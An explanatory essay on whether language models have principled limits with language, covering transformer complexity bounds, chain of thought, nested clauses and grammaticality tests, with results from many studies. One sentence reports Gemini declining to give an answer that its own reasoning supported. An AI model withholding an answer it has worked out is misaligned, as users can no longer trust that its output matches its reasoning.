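# Do large language models have principled limits on what they can do with language?

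## What would count as a principled limit on a model's language?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which hold conversations, translate, and write essays and stories. People disagree about whether there is a limit in principle to what these programs can do with language, or whether developers will eventually fix the failures that remain.

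The idea that machines have a limit of this sort is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people, and proposed two ways to tell them from real people. The first was to talk to them. Descartes granted that a machine could utter words, even words suited to what someone did to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But it could not vary its words to fit the meaning of whatever anyone might say to it, as even the least intelligent person can. The second was to test them on a wide range of tasks, since a machine might outdo people at many but would still fail at others. He based both tests on the argument that reason is "a universal instrument" that helps in any circumstances, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts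 for each thing it does, and no machine could in practice hold enough of them to cover every circumstance.

This is already a principled limit in the modern sense, because Descartes derives a failure of behaviour from a fact about design. He also sets a low bar, since a machine only has to match the least gifted speaker in ordinary talk. His premise about separate parts now looks wrong, because one network with one set of learned numbers replies on almost any subject. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that models reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

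The linguist Noam Chomsky developed Descartes' conversation test into what he called the creative aspect of language use: speech that is unbounded, appropriate to the circumstances, and free of stimulus control, meaning that circumstances prompt an utterance without causing it. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, argues that language models do not reproduce this. Readers can check from the text alone whether a model's replies are appropriate and whether it keeps producing new sentences. Freedom from stimulus control concerns what causes the text, which readers cannot determine from a transcript, so it bears more on whether models are agents than on what they can write.

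### How a language model produces text

The unit that a model reads and writes is the token, usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get a high probability. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay.

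Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) come from training. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates those numbers with information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" into the numbers for "it". One run from the input to the next token is called a forward pass. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, each forward pass has a fixed number of successive steps, however hard the question is.

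Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes up to trillions of words and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The usual measure of error is −log P(actual next token), averaged over the text. It would reach zero only if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, which it can't do because people's next words are never fully predictable. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample prompts with good responses, on human rankings of responses and, for so-called reasoning models, on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment, efforts to improve capabilities increasingly focus on post-training.

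A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each forward pass takes in everything written so far, so the model can spread a problem too long for one pass over hundreds. Developers also wrap the model in software that assembles prompts, stores notes, and runs code or web searches that the model requests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness.

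### Principled limits and contingent weaknesses

A principled limit is a bound that follows from a system's design, training data or training objective, and that more scale or better training of the same kind would not remove. A contingent weakness is a failure of particular models that more scale, different training or better prompting could remove. The two look the same in a transcript. A model may get a sentence wrong because no model of its kind could get it right, or because its developers gave it too few examples. A list of failures therefore cannot establish a principled limit. That requires an argument from the design and evidence that the failure persists as models of that design improve. If even one system covered by the argument reliably does the supposedly impossible thing, the argument is wrong.

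Some arguments for a principled limit start from the model's architecture. These are the most exact, because the fixed depth of a forward pass lets mathematicians prove theorems about what transformers cannot compute. Other arguments start from the training data. Their premise is that text lacks something a competent speaker needs, and that more of the same text would not supply it. It is unclear how much is missing from text. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) that people convey a great deal of science and everyday knowledge through language, so a model can learn it from language.

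The training objective is the third possible source of a principled limit. A system that has learned to produce probable text might go wrong where the right answer is improbable. McCoy and colleagues, whose work van Duijn and colleagues summarise, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Reasoning models later did much better, so the low scores were largely contingent. But the probability of the answer still affected both their accuracy and the length of their reasoning. Because this sensitivity to probability has persisted through one large change in training, it is a better candidate for an effect of the objective.

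A model's training objective does not by itself establish a limit on what the model can do. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) describes prompting a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" as really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of public text. Some conclude from this description that a model can only predict tokens, and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting the next token of existing text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

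The second mistake matters more, since Shanahan maintains that the description holds even after fine-tuning. Even if it does, "predicts the next token" describes the form of the output and leaves open what computation produces the prediction. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that models learn to represent sentences as phrases within phrases as they get better at prediction, though nobody trains them to do so. Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets, and found candidate rhyme words already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the planned word or injected another, the second line changed. So although the model emits one token at a time, its choice of token can depend on one still many steps away.

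Shanahan does not commit the fallacy. The paper criticizes the careless use of words such as "knows" and "believes". It describes the basic function of continuing text as "extraordinarily versatile" and sets no limit on the text a model can produce.

### Three questions for any proposed limit

A claim about a limit should specify the system it applies to. One forward pass, a text-only model, and a model that writes out steps and uses tools are different systems, and a limit on one often doesn't apply to another. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the analogy of a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. The so-called reversal curse shows how much the choice of system can matter. Models whose training data state a fact in the form "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A". For example, they can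 name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. When the facts are in the prompt, however, models reverse them without difficulty. The failure is therefore in recall from the weights, and it would be wrong to report it as an inability to handle symmetrical relations.

A limit that people share may be an interesting fact about finite systems, but it cannot distinguish machine language from human language. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other creatures against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies it to tests of syntax, where a critic may demand near-perfect accuracy from a network while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. A limit can also affect people and models to different degrees. People are sensitive to probability too, since they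 overlook typing errors in predictable sentences, but van Duijn and colleagues consider a gap as wide as 51% to 13% much larger than a robust grasp of the task would allow.

The remaining question is whether the limit affects real language use, at its usual lengths and in its usual tasks. A theorem about inputs of unlimited length may have no consequences for a sentence of thirty words. Artificial tasks raise a similar doubt. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the human average at continuing patterns of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Holding a conversation doesn't require continuing patterns in a scrambled alphabet, so failure at that task is weak evidence of a limit on ordinary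 language. It is better evidence about whether a skill extends beyond familiar material, which is why researchers build such tests.

### What competence means

The relevant standard for ordinary language is the minimally competent linguistic agent, a system that can take part in ordinary written exchange and give well-formed, fitting replies on open-ended subjects. It need not match experts. This standard is close to Descartes' own. The agent also doesn't need a grammarian's skills. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, mentions a five-year-old who uses language very competently but cannot draw a parse tree or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

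Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic ability into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and regularities. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, that the dogs in my bedroom "are" asleep despite the singular noun next to the verb, and that "a beautiful five days" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the use of language to do things in the world, such as reasoning, making requests or flattering someone, and it draws on abilities not specific to language. The evidence for the split comes from people. Brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic or logic, and some patients who have lost nearly all language to a stroke can still play chess.

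Mahowald and colleagues use this distinction to warn against inferring that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, or that whatever is bad at thought must be bad at language. They judged models to be near human level in formal English and patchy in functional tasks, but that judgment describes the systems of 2023 and early 2024. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the two competences are also separate inside a model. Van Dijk and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests could show such a separation. A patient without language can still show thought by composing music, but every test of a text model's reasoning has to be given as text. The distinction is still useful for sorting tasks.

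Competence also contrasts with performance. In this sense, competence is what a speaker or system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion under limits of memory, attention or test format. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because of panic. To avoid assuming that models have knowledge in the human sense, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

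Not everyone thinks the contrast applies to models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) raises the objection that more time or working memory would help a person with a sentence full of nested clauses, but that there is no reason to expect the same of current models. This is too strong as a general claim about models. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it settled on "glow sticks". The extra computation changed the answer, but the problem tested common sense, so the narrower claim about nested clauses remains open.

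### What a fair comparison with people needs

If performance can hide competence, comparing people and models is informative only when both are tested under the same conditions, including the same instructions and practice. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been tested without any. Given prompts with a few worked examples, models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people saw.

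The response format has to match as well. Hu and Frank compared two ways to test whether a model registers that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. One was to ask the model which sentence was better, and the other was to compare the probabilities it assigned to each. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar is an additional task.

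The test material must be absent from the training data, because otherwise a high score may reflect memory. For this reason, Millière and Buckner recommend testing models on new items in carefully controlled conditions. Models memorise some passages word for word, although they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

Lastly, "human performance" has to mean the scores of a stated group: average adults, students or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Many benchmarks have only an answer key and no such group. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people items from nine well-known benchmarks. On average, people agreed with the official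 answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The nine benchmarks deal largely with matters of judgement, such as irony and moral permissibility, so the disagreement reflects badly on the answer keys more than on the people. A model that scored 95% on them would be above human level by the key because it answered differently from people. The choice of group can matter just as much. A model might write worse stories than published novelists but better ones than most adults, so a report that it falls "below human level" would be true only in comparison with the novelists.

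## What can a transformer not compute, and does it matter for nested sentences?

The theorems about what a transformer cannot compute start from its fixed number of layers. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, one layer at a time. In each layer, attention can use information about earlier tokens only from the previous layer's output. If a conclusion depends on a long series of steps that each need the previous step's result, the model has to complete the whole series within the layers it has. A longer prompt adds tokens to process in parallel but no layers.

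### What one forward pass can compute

Computer scientists make this precise by comparing a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. In the circuit class TC⁰, the depth stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The smaller class AC⁰ has no MAJORITY gate.

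William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, one forward pass cannot compute anything outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain how proofs of this kind work. The method is to replace each part of each layer with a small circuit that gives the same result. Attention is the hardest part to replace, because it averages numbers from up to n tokens, where n is the length of the input, but a circuit of fixed depth can do this with MAJORITY gates. Stacking the circuits for all the layers gives one larger circuit whose depth does not depend on n. The argument works for any weights, so training cannot remove the limit.

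One assumption of the theorem is that precision, the number of bits in each number the model computes with, can grow in proportion to log n. For a prompt of 256,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 18, which is close to the 16 bits that many real models use. A transformer with unlimited precision could compute much more, but no machine has that. If the precision is fixed, a transformer can compute only what is in AC⁰. An even average over n tokens gives each token a weight of 1/n, which eventually rounds to zero as n grows.

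The theorem also covers inputs of every length, whereas a real model accepts only a limited number of tokens. It therefore doesn't show at what length a particular model will fail, or whether the model could accept an input that long.

Michael Hahn had proved a tighter limit in 2020 for simplified transformers with "hard" attention, in which each token takes information only from the most relevant position. No matter how it is trained, such a transformer cannot always tell whether a long string has an odd or even number of 1s, or whether two kinds of brackets are correctly nested. Real models use softmax attention, which blends information from many tokens. Both of Hahn's problems are in TC⁰, and Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ if their layers are wide enough. So the bracket result does not carry over to the more realistic model.

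### Five people swapping seats

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve sit in seats 1 to 5, and each sentence of a story reports one swap: "Ann and Ben swap seats. Ben and Dev swap seats. Ann and Eve swap seats." After the first sentence the order is Ben, Ann, Cara, Dev, Eve. After the second it is Dev, Ann, Cara, Ben, Eve, and after the third it is Dev, Eve, Cara, Ben, Ann. The model has to give the final order without writing anything else first.

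Some versions of this story are easy. If Ann swaps only with Ben, and Cara only with Dev, then Ann is in her own seat whenever she and Ben have swapped an even number of times. The model only needs to count swaps, which a TC⁰ circuit can do. But AC⁰ circuits can't, which has been proved unconditionally, so a transformer whose precision doesn't grow with the length of the story must fail on some long stories even of this simple kind.

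When anyone can swap with anyone, counting is not enough, because the order of the swaps matters. If Ben and Dev had swapped before Ann and Ben did, Ann would have been in seat 4 after two sentences instead of seat 2. A natural way for the model to work in parallel is to find the joint effect of sentences 1 and 2, of sentences 3 and 4, and so on, then combine those results in pairs, and repeat. Each round halves the number of pieces, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows only as log n, but a long enough sequence of swaps still needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out.

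NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows as log n and each gate has at most two inputs. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that keeping track of five objects as they change places is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Five is the smallest number for which this holds, since a TC⁰ circuit can track four. So if NC¹ contains any problem that TC⁰ does not, neither TC⁰ circuits nor a single forward pass can follow stories of every length about five people swapping seats.

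Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving strong lower bounds against TC⁰ "a central open problem". In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC⁰ differs even from the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which contains NC¹. AI systems have since settled several old questions in the field, but apparently not this one. It is not among the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as of October 7. In a November 24 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that a new proof from Anthropic, which separates two classes of algebraic circuits, supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

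If the assumption is true, every model has some input length beyond which a single pass fails, but for any given length, a deep enough model could in principle succeed. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that a transformer can follow any process with a finite number of states if its depth grows as the logarithm of the input's length. The story is such a process, because five people have 120 possible seatings. With the pairing method, doubling the number of layers would take a model from a thousand swaps to a million.

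### What writing out the steps changes

The limit disappears when the model may write before it answers. It can write the new seating after each sentence, so each forward pass only has to look up the latest seating and apply the next swap, which takes the same small amount of work however long the story is. The model does have to write one seating for every swap. A person hearing the story can update the seating silently as each sentence arrives, but a transformer has to write its intermediate results as text to use them in another pass.

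How much computing power a transformer gains from writing depends on how much it writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer still cannot compute anything outside TC⁰ if the number of tokens it writes grows only as log n. If the number grows in proportion to n, the transformer can compute anything that takes a computer time proportional to n. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. These last two results are for an idealised form of attention. With no cap on writing, a transformer is Turing-complete, meaning that it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

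A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A transformer has no tape, so in the proofs it writes a token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position. It then finds the last step at which the machine was in that position and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

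Early proofs of this kind relied on hard attention or on very high precision. In 2026 Jiang and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed size with ordinary softmax attention is Turing-complete too, but at an enormous cost in steps. Brösamle and Eckstein found a much cheaper construction by letting the number of layers grow slowly with the length of the computation. They compare the costs of simulating a machine that runs for t steps and uses s cells of tape, which are as follows up to constant factors:

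| Construction | Tokens written | Tokens kept in view | Bits of precision | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, fixed size (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) | t | t | log t | fixed |
| Softmax attention, fixed size (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) | exponential in t | exponential in t | t | fixed |
| Softmax attention, growing size | t | t | log log t | log t |
| Softmax attention, growing size, with summaries | t | s | log log s | log s |

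In the last row, the model occasionally stops, writes a summary of its progress, and continues from the summary alone. The amount of text it must keep in view then depends on how much memory the task needs instead of how long the task takes. For the seating story, the summary would be a list of five names and a note of which sentence comes next. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens, far more than any model will read.

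Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search procedure. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the full text in context failed once it passed a certain length. Making those models larger helped, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This fits Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem better than the earlier ones. But they note that transformers are hard to train on tasks that require tracking a changing state, as the seating story does.

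How much a transformer gains from writing out steps also depends on its design. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, with fixed precision and no information about the position of each token. Even when these models generate text step by step, whether they accept an input depends only on how often each token occurs in it, up to some maximum count, so they could not tell two orders of the same swaps apart. If their output never ends, it eventually repeats itself forever. This result does not apply to chatbots, which have position information, but it shows that writing out steps is not enough by itself.

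A chatbot that reasons in writing can therefore carry out long computations despite its fixed number of layers, but it must write out more steps. It is still subject to the limits on computability that apply to every computer, which matter mainly for the later question of whether a model must state falsehoods.

### Nested clauses and human memory

Long stories about seat swaps are rare, so a more natural place to look for a limit is in sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died." The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Linguists call this centre-embedding because each inner clause sits in the middle of the one around it. The reader meets three nouns before the first verb and then has to match the verbs to the nouns in reverse order. "The dog chased the cat that bit the mouse that died" gives the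 same information and is easy to read because each noun is close to its verb.

Most people find the first sentence very hard. Since the early 1960s, linguists have generally favored the explanation that English grammar allows such nesting but readers run out of working memory, over the alternative that the grammar forbids nesting beyond a certain depth. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* gives some reasons. The difficulty grows with each level of nesting, and it varies with details such as whether the innermost noun is a pronoun, as in "the cat that I chased". A sentence that breaks a rule of grammar, such as "John ate apple the", is simply bad, and readers can tell without a struggle.

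The TC⁰ bound does not stop a transformer from processing such sentences. In a purely nested sentence, the first verb goes with the last noun, the second verb with the second-to-last noun, and so on, so a transformer can match them by counting. Real sentences also rarely have clauses nested more than two deep. If a model fails on the mouse sentence, the likely cause is what it learned in training, since one forward pass can easily compute the matches.

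### How well models read nested sentences

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the next verb. In "The keys that the man holds are", the inner subject "man" needs "holds" and the outer subject "keys" needs "are". The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb, but they did much worse when the researchers added three words before it, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are".

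"Below chance" in the title refers to the models' performance on the inner verb in one condition, where a singular subject came between two plural nouns, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets". The models gave the incorrect "hold" a higher probability than "holds" more than half of the time. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it was further from its subject. In the earlier Italian experiment used for comparison, people also had more trouble with the inner verb but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers fall short in recursive processing, which means handling structures that contain smaller structures of the same kind.

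Lampinen replied that only the people had received instructions and practice. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that he tested two versions of Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, after showing them two or eight example sentences. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex structures. The larger one beat people on almost all structures, and eight examples improved both. Lampinen pointed out that two examples contain less information than the people's instructions did. *Language Models as Models of Language* adds that people may also need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences.

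The models could probably already handle the nesting, and the examples made clear what kind of text to continue. It is less likely that the examples taught the models something they had lacked, because two sentences are very little to learn a grammar from and examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights. If the models already had the ability, the original result was a contingent weakness that a small change in the prompt was enough to remove.

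A model may choose the right verb form without having worked out who did what. Two studies from October 2025 test understanding more directly with comprehension questions. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 models the same questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. One kind had two levels of nesting, like the mouse sentence, with a question about the innermost clause. Each person saw only one test sentence, shown one word at a time at two words per second, and then had five seconds to answer.

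People got 28.3% of the questions right on average. On the doubly nested sentences they scored 32.3%, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both scored 98%. But this time the unequal conditions favoured the models, which had the whole sentence available, while people could not look back and scored nothing for a late answer. Even on sentences with a single nested clause, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", people got only 36.9%, where a coin toss would have given 50%. The experiment is good evidence that people lose track of nested clauses when they have to rely on memory, but it does not show how well they would read the same sentences on a page.

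The strongest models had more trouble with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation that later words correct. An example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" When set to think briefly, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the four garden-path types and 93.7% on the other three. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that a large working memory helps with nesting but does not help a reader discard a wrong interpretation. When they let GPT-5 think for longer, its overall average rose from about 66% to about 89%, with nearly all the gain on garden-path sentences. Some remaining errors are debatable. The official answer to the deer question is "no", although the sentence does not say what the man was hunting.

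Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested deeper nesting, with 9,720 questions about sentences with one to six levels. Half the sentences described likely events, such as a cat pouncing after a mouse evaded it. The other half had the same structure but matched actions with the wrong characters, such as an airplane whistling at a bicycle. A model that works out the structure should do equally well on both halves. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3, and compared each with a version that reasons before it answers.

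Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at one level of nesting to between 24% and 52% at six levels, depending on the model. The models also relied more on plausibility as the nesting got deeper. On simple questions about who did what, Claude scored above 95% on both plausible and implausible sentences at one level. At six levels, it scored 80.9% on the plausible sentences and 43.0% on the implausible ones. With reasoning switched on, those scores rose to 94.6% and 91.9%.

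Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot fully overcome "fundamental structural processing limitations", because Claude still got only about 60% of the hardest questions right at six levels of nesting. But those questions are hard for reasons other than nesting. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one asks about the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the official answer is that there was none. Without reasoning, Claude got only 44.5% of the hardest questions right at a single level, in plausible sentences whose structure it could clearly follow. The simple questions test structure better, and on those, reasoning removed nearly all of the effect of depth.

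This improvement has drawbacks. To answer one question about an implausible sentence, Claude wrote 601 tokens and DeepSeek wrote 3,498, many of them repetitive. Gemini declined to give the answer that the sentence's structure required, even though its reasoning contained the necessary information. In other cases, models counted the characters in a sentence correctly but switched to a wrong number after further reasoning.

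It is unclear whether people rely on plausibility in the same way. Madhusudan and colleagues report that it had no consistent effect on people, but they tested only 24 volunteers, on sentences with up to four levels. On plausible sentences, people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as the nesting deepened. Each score comes from three people answering six questions, so the higher score at four levels could easily be chance.

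### Whether a model should share human difficulties

These results suggest that good models can read nested sentences that most people can't follow when they have to rely on memory. The linguist Roni Katzir counts this against the models as theories of human language, though not against their ability to use it. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi had proposed in 2023 that language models explain human linguistic ability better than anything from the tradition that Chomsky founded. Katzir and colleagues reply, in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, that a theory of human language has to explain why people struggle with the mouse sentence. The traditional explanation is that people have a grammar that allows unlimited nesting but too little memory to process it. Katzir and colleagues argue that current models have no such division between competence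 and performance, and so don't explain why the difficulty grows with depth.

Letting Claude write out its reasoning more than doubled its score on the deepest implausible sentences, so one part of this argument, the doubt that more time would help a model with nested clauses, has not held up. Some models' pattern of difficulty also partly matches people's. Amouyal and colleagues found that the seven sentence types had nearly the same order of difficulty for o4-mini as for people, with a correlation of 0.93, though seven items is a small number for a correlation. They also found that only models of intermediate strength had the human gap between the difficult sentences and simpler versions of them, since very weak models did badly on both and very strong models did well on both.

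Katzir's main point still holds, because a system that scores 98% where people score 32% does not explain people's mistakes. But that point is irrelevant to whether there is a limit on what models can do. A calculator gets sums right even though it is a poor model of how children learn arithmetic.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reach a similar conclusion from reading times. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can use a model's probabilities to predict how long readers will spend on each word. Until about 2022, the better a model predicted the next word, the better it predicted reading times. Then the relationship reversed. Newer models assign high probabilities to words that surprise most human readers.

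Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of memory, long-term and short-term. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models retain much more of their training text than people do of what they read. The fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo is therefore much less surprising to a model than to most people. In the short term, attention gives a transformer access to every earlier word in its input without any fading, even from thousands of words back.

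The relevant limit for nested clauses is short-term memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", people slow down at "ate" because they have lost track of which animal ate. The models' probabilities do not predict this slowdown. Models are also much less likely than people to accept a sentence like "The keys on the table is rusty", in which the nearer noun interferes with the real subject. When researchers weaken a model's access to earlier words, its predictions usually fit human reading times better.

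Oh and Linzen also report that models predict only mild difficulty with garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", while GPT-5 scores low on sentences of that type. These findings can both be true because the two studies measure different things. A model may give a reasonable probability to the word that shows the first interpretation is wrong and still answer a later question as if that interpretation were true.

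Oh and Linzen want models with more human-like memory for use in psychology. They suggest training them on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters and building in some form of forgetting. The best-established limit on processing nested sentences is therefore that of human readers, and researchers have to work deliberately to give a model the same limit.

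## Do models judge grammar as people do?

Nested clauses are only a small part of grammar. To study the rest, linguists often ask speakers whether sentences sound acceptable. In 1957 Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody had any reason to say but which English speakers accept as grammatical, unlike the same words in reverse. A sentence can therefore be grammatical without being probable. Language models are trained to predict text, and if they learn only which text is probable, they might have no separate way to tell which text is grammatical. Katzir has called the distinction "entirely foreign" to them.

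### Asking and comparing

A researcher can test a model's grammatical judgment by asking it "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", adding a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", and recording whether the model answers yes or no.

The other way is to look at the model's probabilities. The researcher gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.1. Researchers often convert a probability P into surprisal, −log₂ P, which is higher for less expected words. Here it is about 1.3 for "are" and 3.3 for "is", so the model gets this item right because the grammatical verb has the lower surprisal. It could not have done so by matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", which is singular and would favor "is".

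A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single feature. If they differ in more than one word, researchers add up the surprisals of all the tokens in each sentence and compare the totals.

Hu and Frank pointed out that answering a question about grammar is an additional task. Comparing probabilities avoids that task and is also closer to ordinary writing, since a model with the numbers above would write "are" four times as often as "is".

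### A dispute over eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, used the first method on two versions of GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT. They tested five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight grammatical phenomena, such as the order of adverbs, and asked each model about each sentence ten times.

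The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 75% of answers were "yes". One version of GPT-3 answered "yes" 89% of the time, so it got nearly all the grammatical sentences right and most of the ungrammatical ones wrong. None of the three models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The answers also changed from one repetition to the next about a fifth of the time.

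Some instability is expected when a program picks tokens at random. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, it will answer "no" three times in ten. Dentella and colleagues argued that this randomness should affect the wording of an answer but not whether it is yes or no. They also tried counting only the more frequent answer to each sentence, but the models did no better, because the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

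Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, with each person assigned one phenomenon. They were about as accurate as the models on grammatical sentences but much more accurate on ungrammatical ones. Their answers also became more stable with repetition, unlike the models'. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not have human-like knowledge of grammar.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) then tested the same material with the second method, writing a partner for each sentence to make a minimal pair. The models were right on all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except nested clauses, where people had scored only 47%. The lower a sentence's surprisal was relative to its partner's, the more often people had called it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two versions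 of GPT-3.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, which marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of participants accepted sentences of this kind. People and models had also done slightly different tasks, since people pressed one of two keys while the models could answer in any words. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but one model. The GPT-3 versions still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, even by the original answer key. This result is stronger evidence against a principled limit than the minimal pairs, because it comes from the critics' own method.

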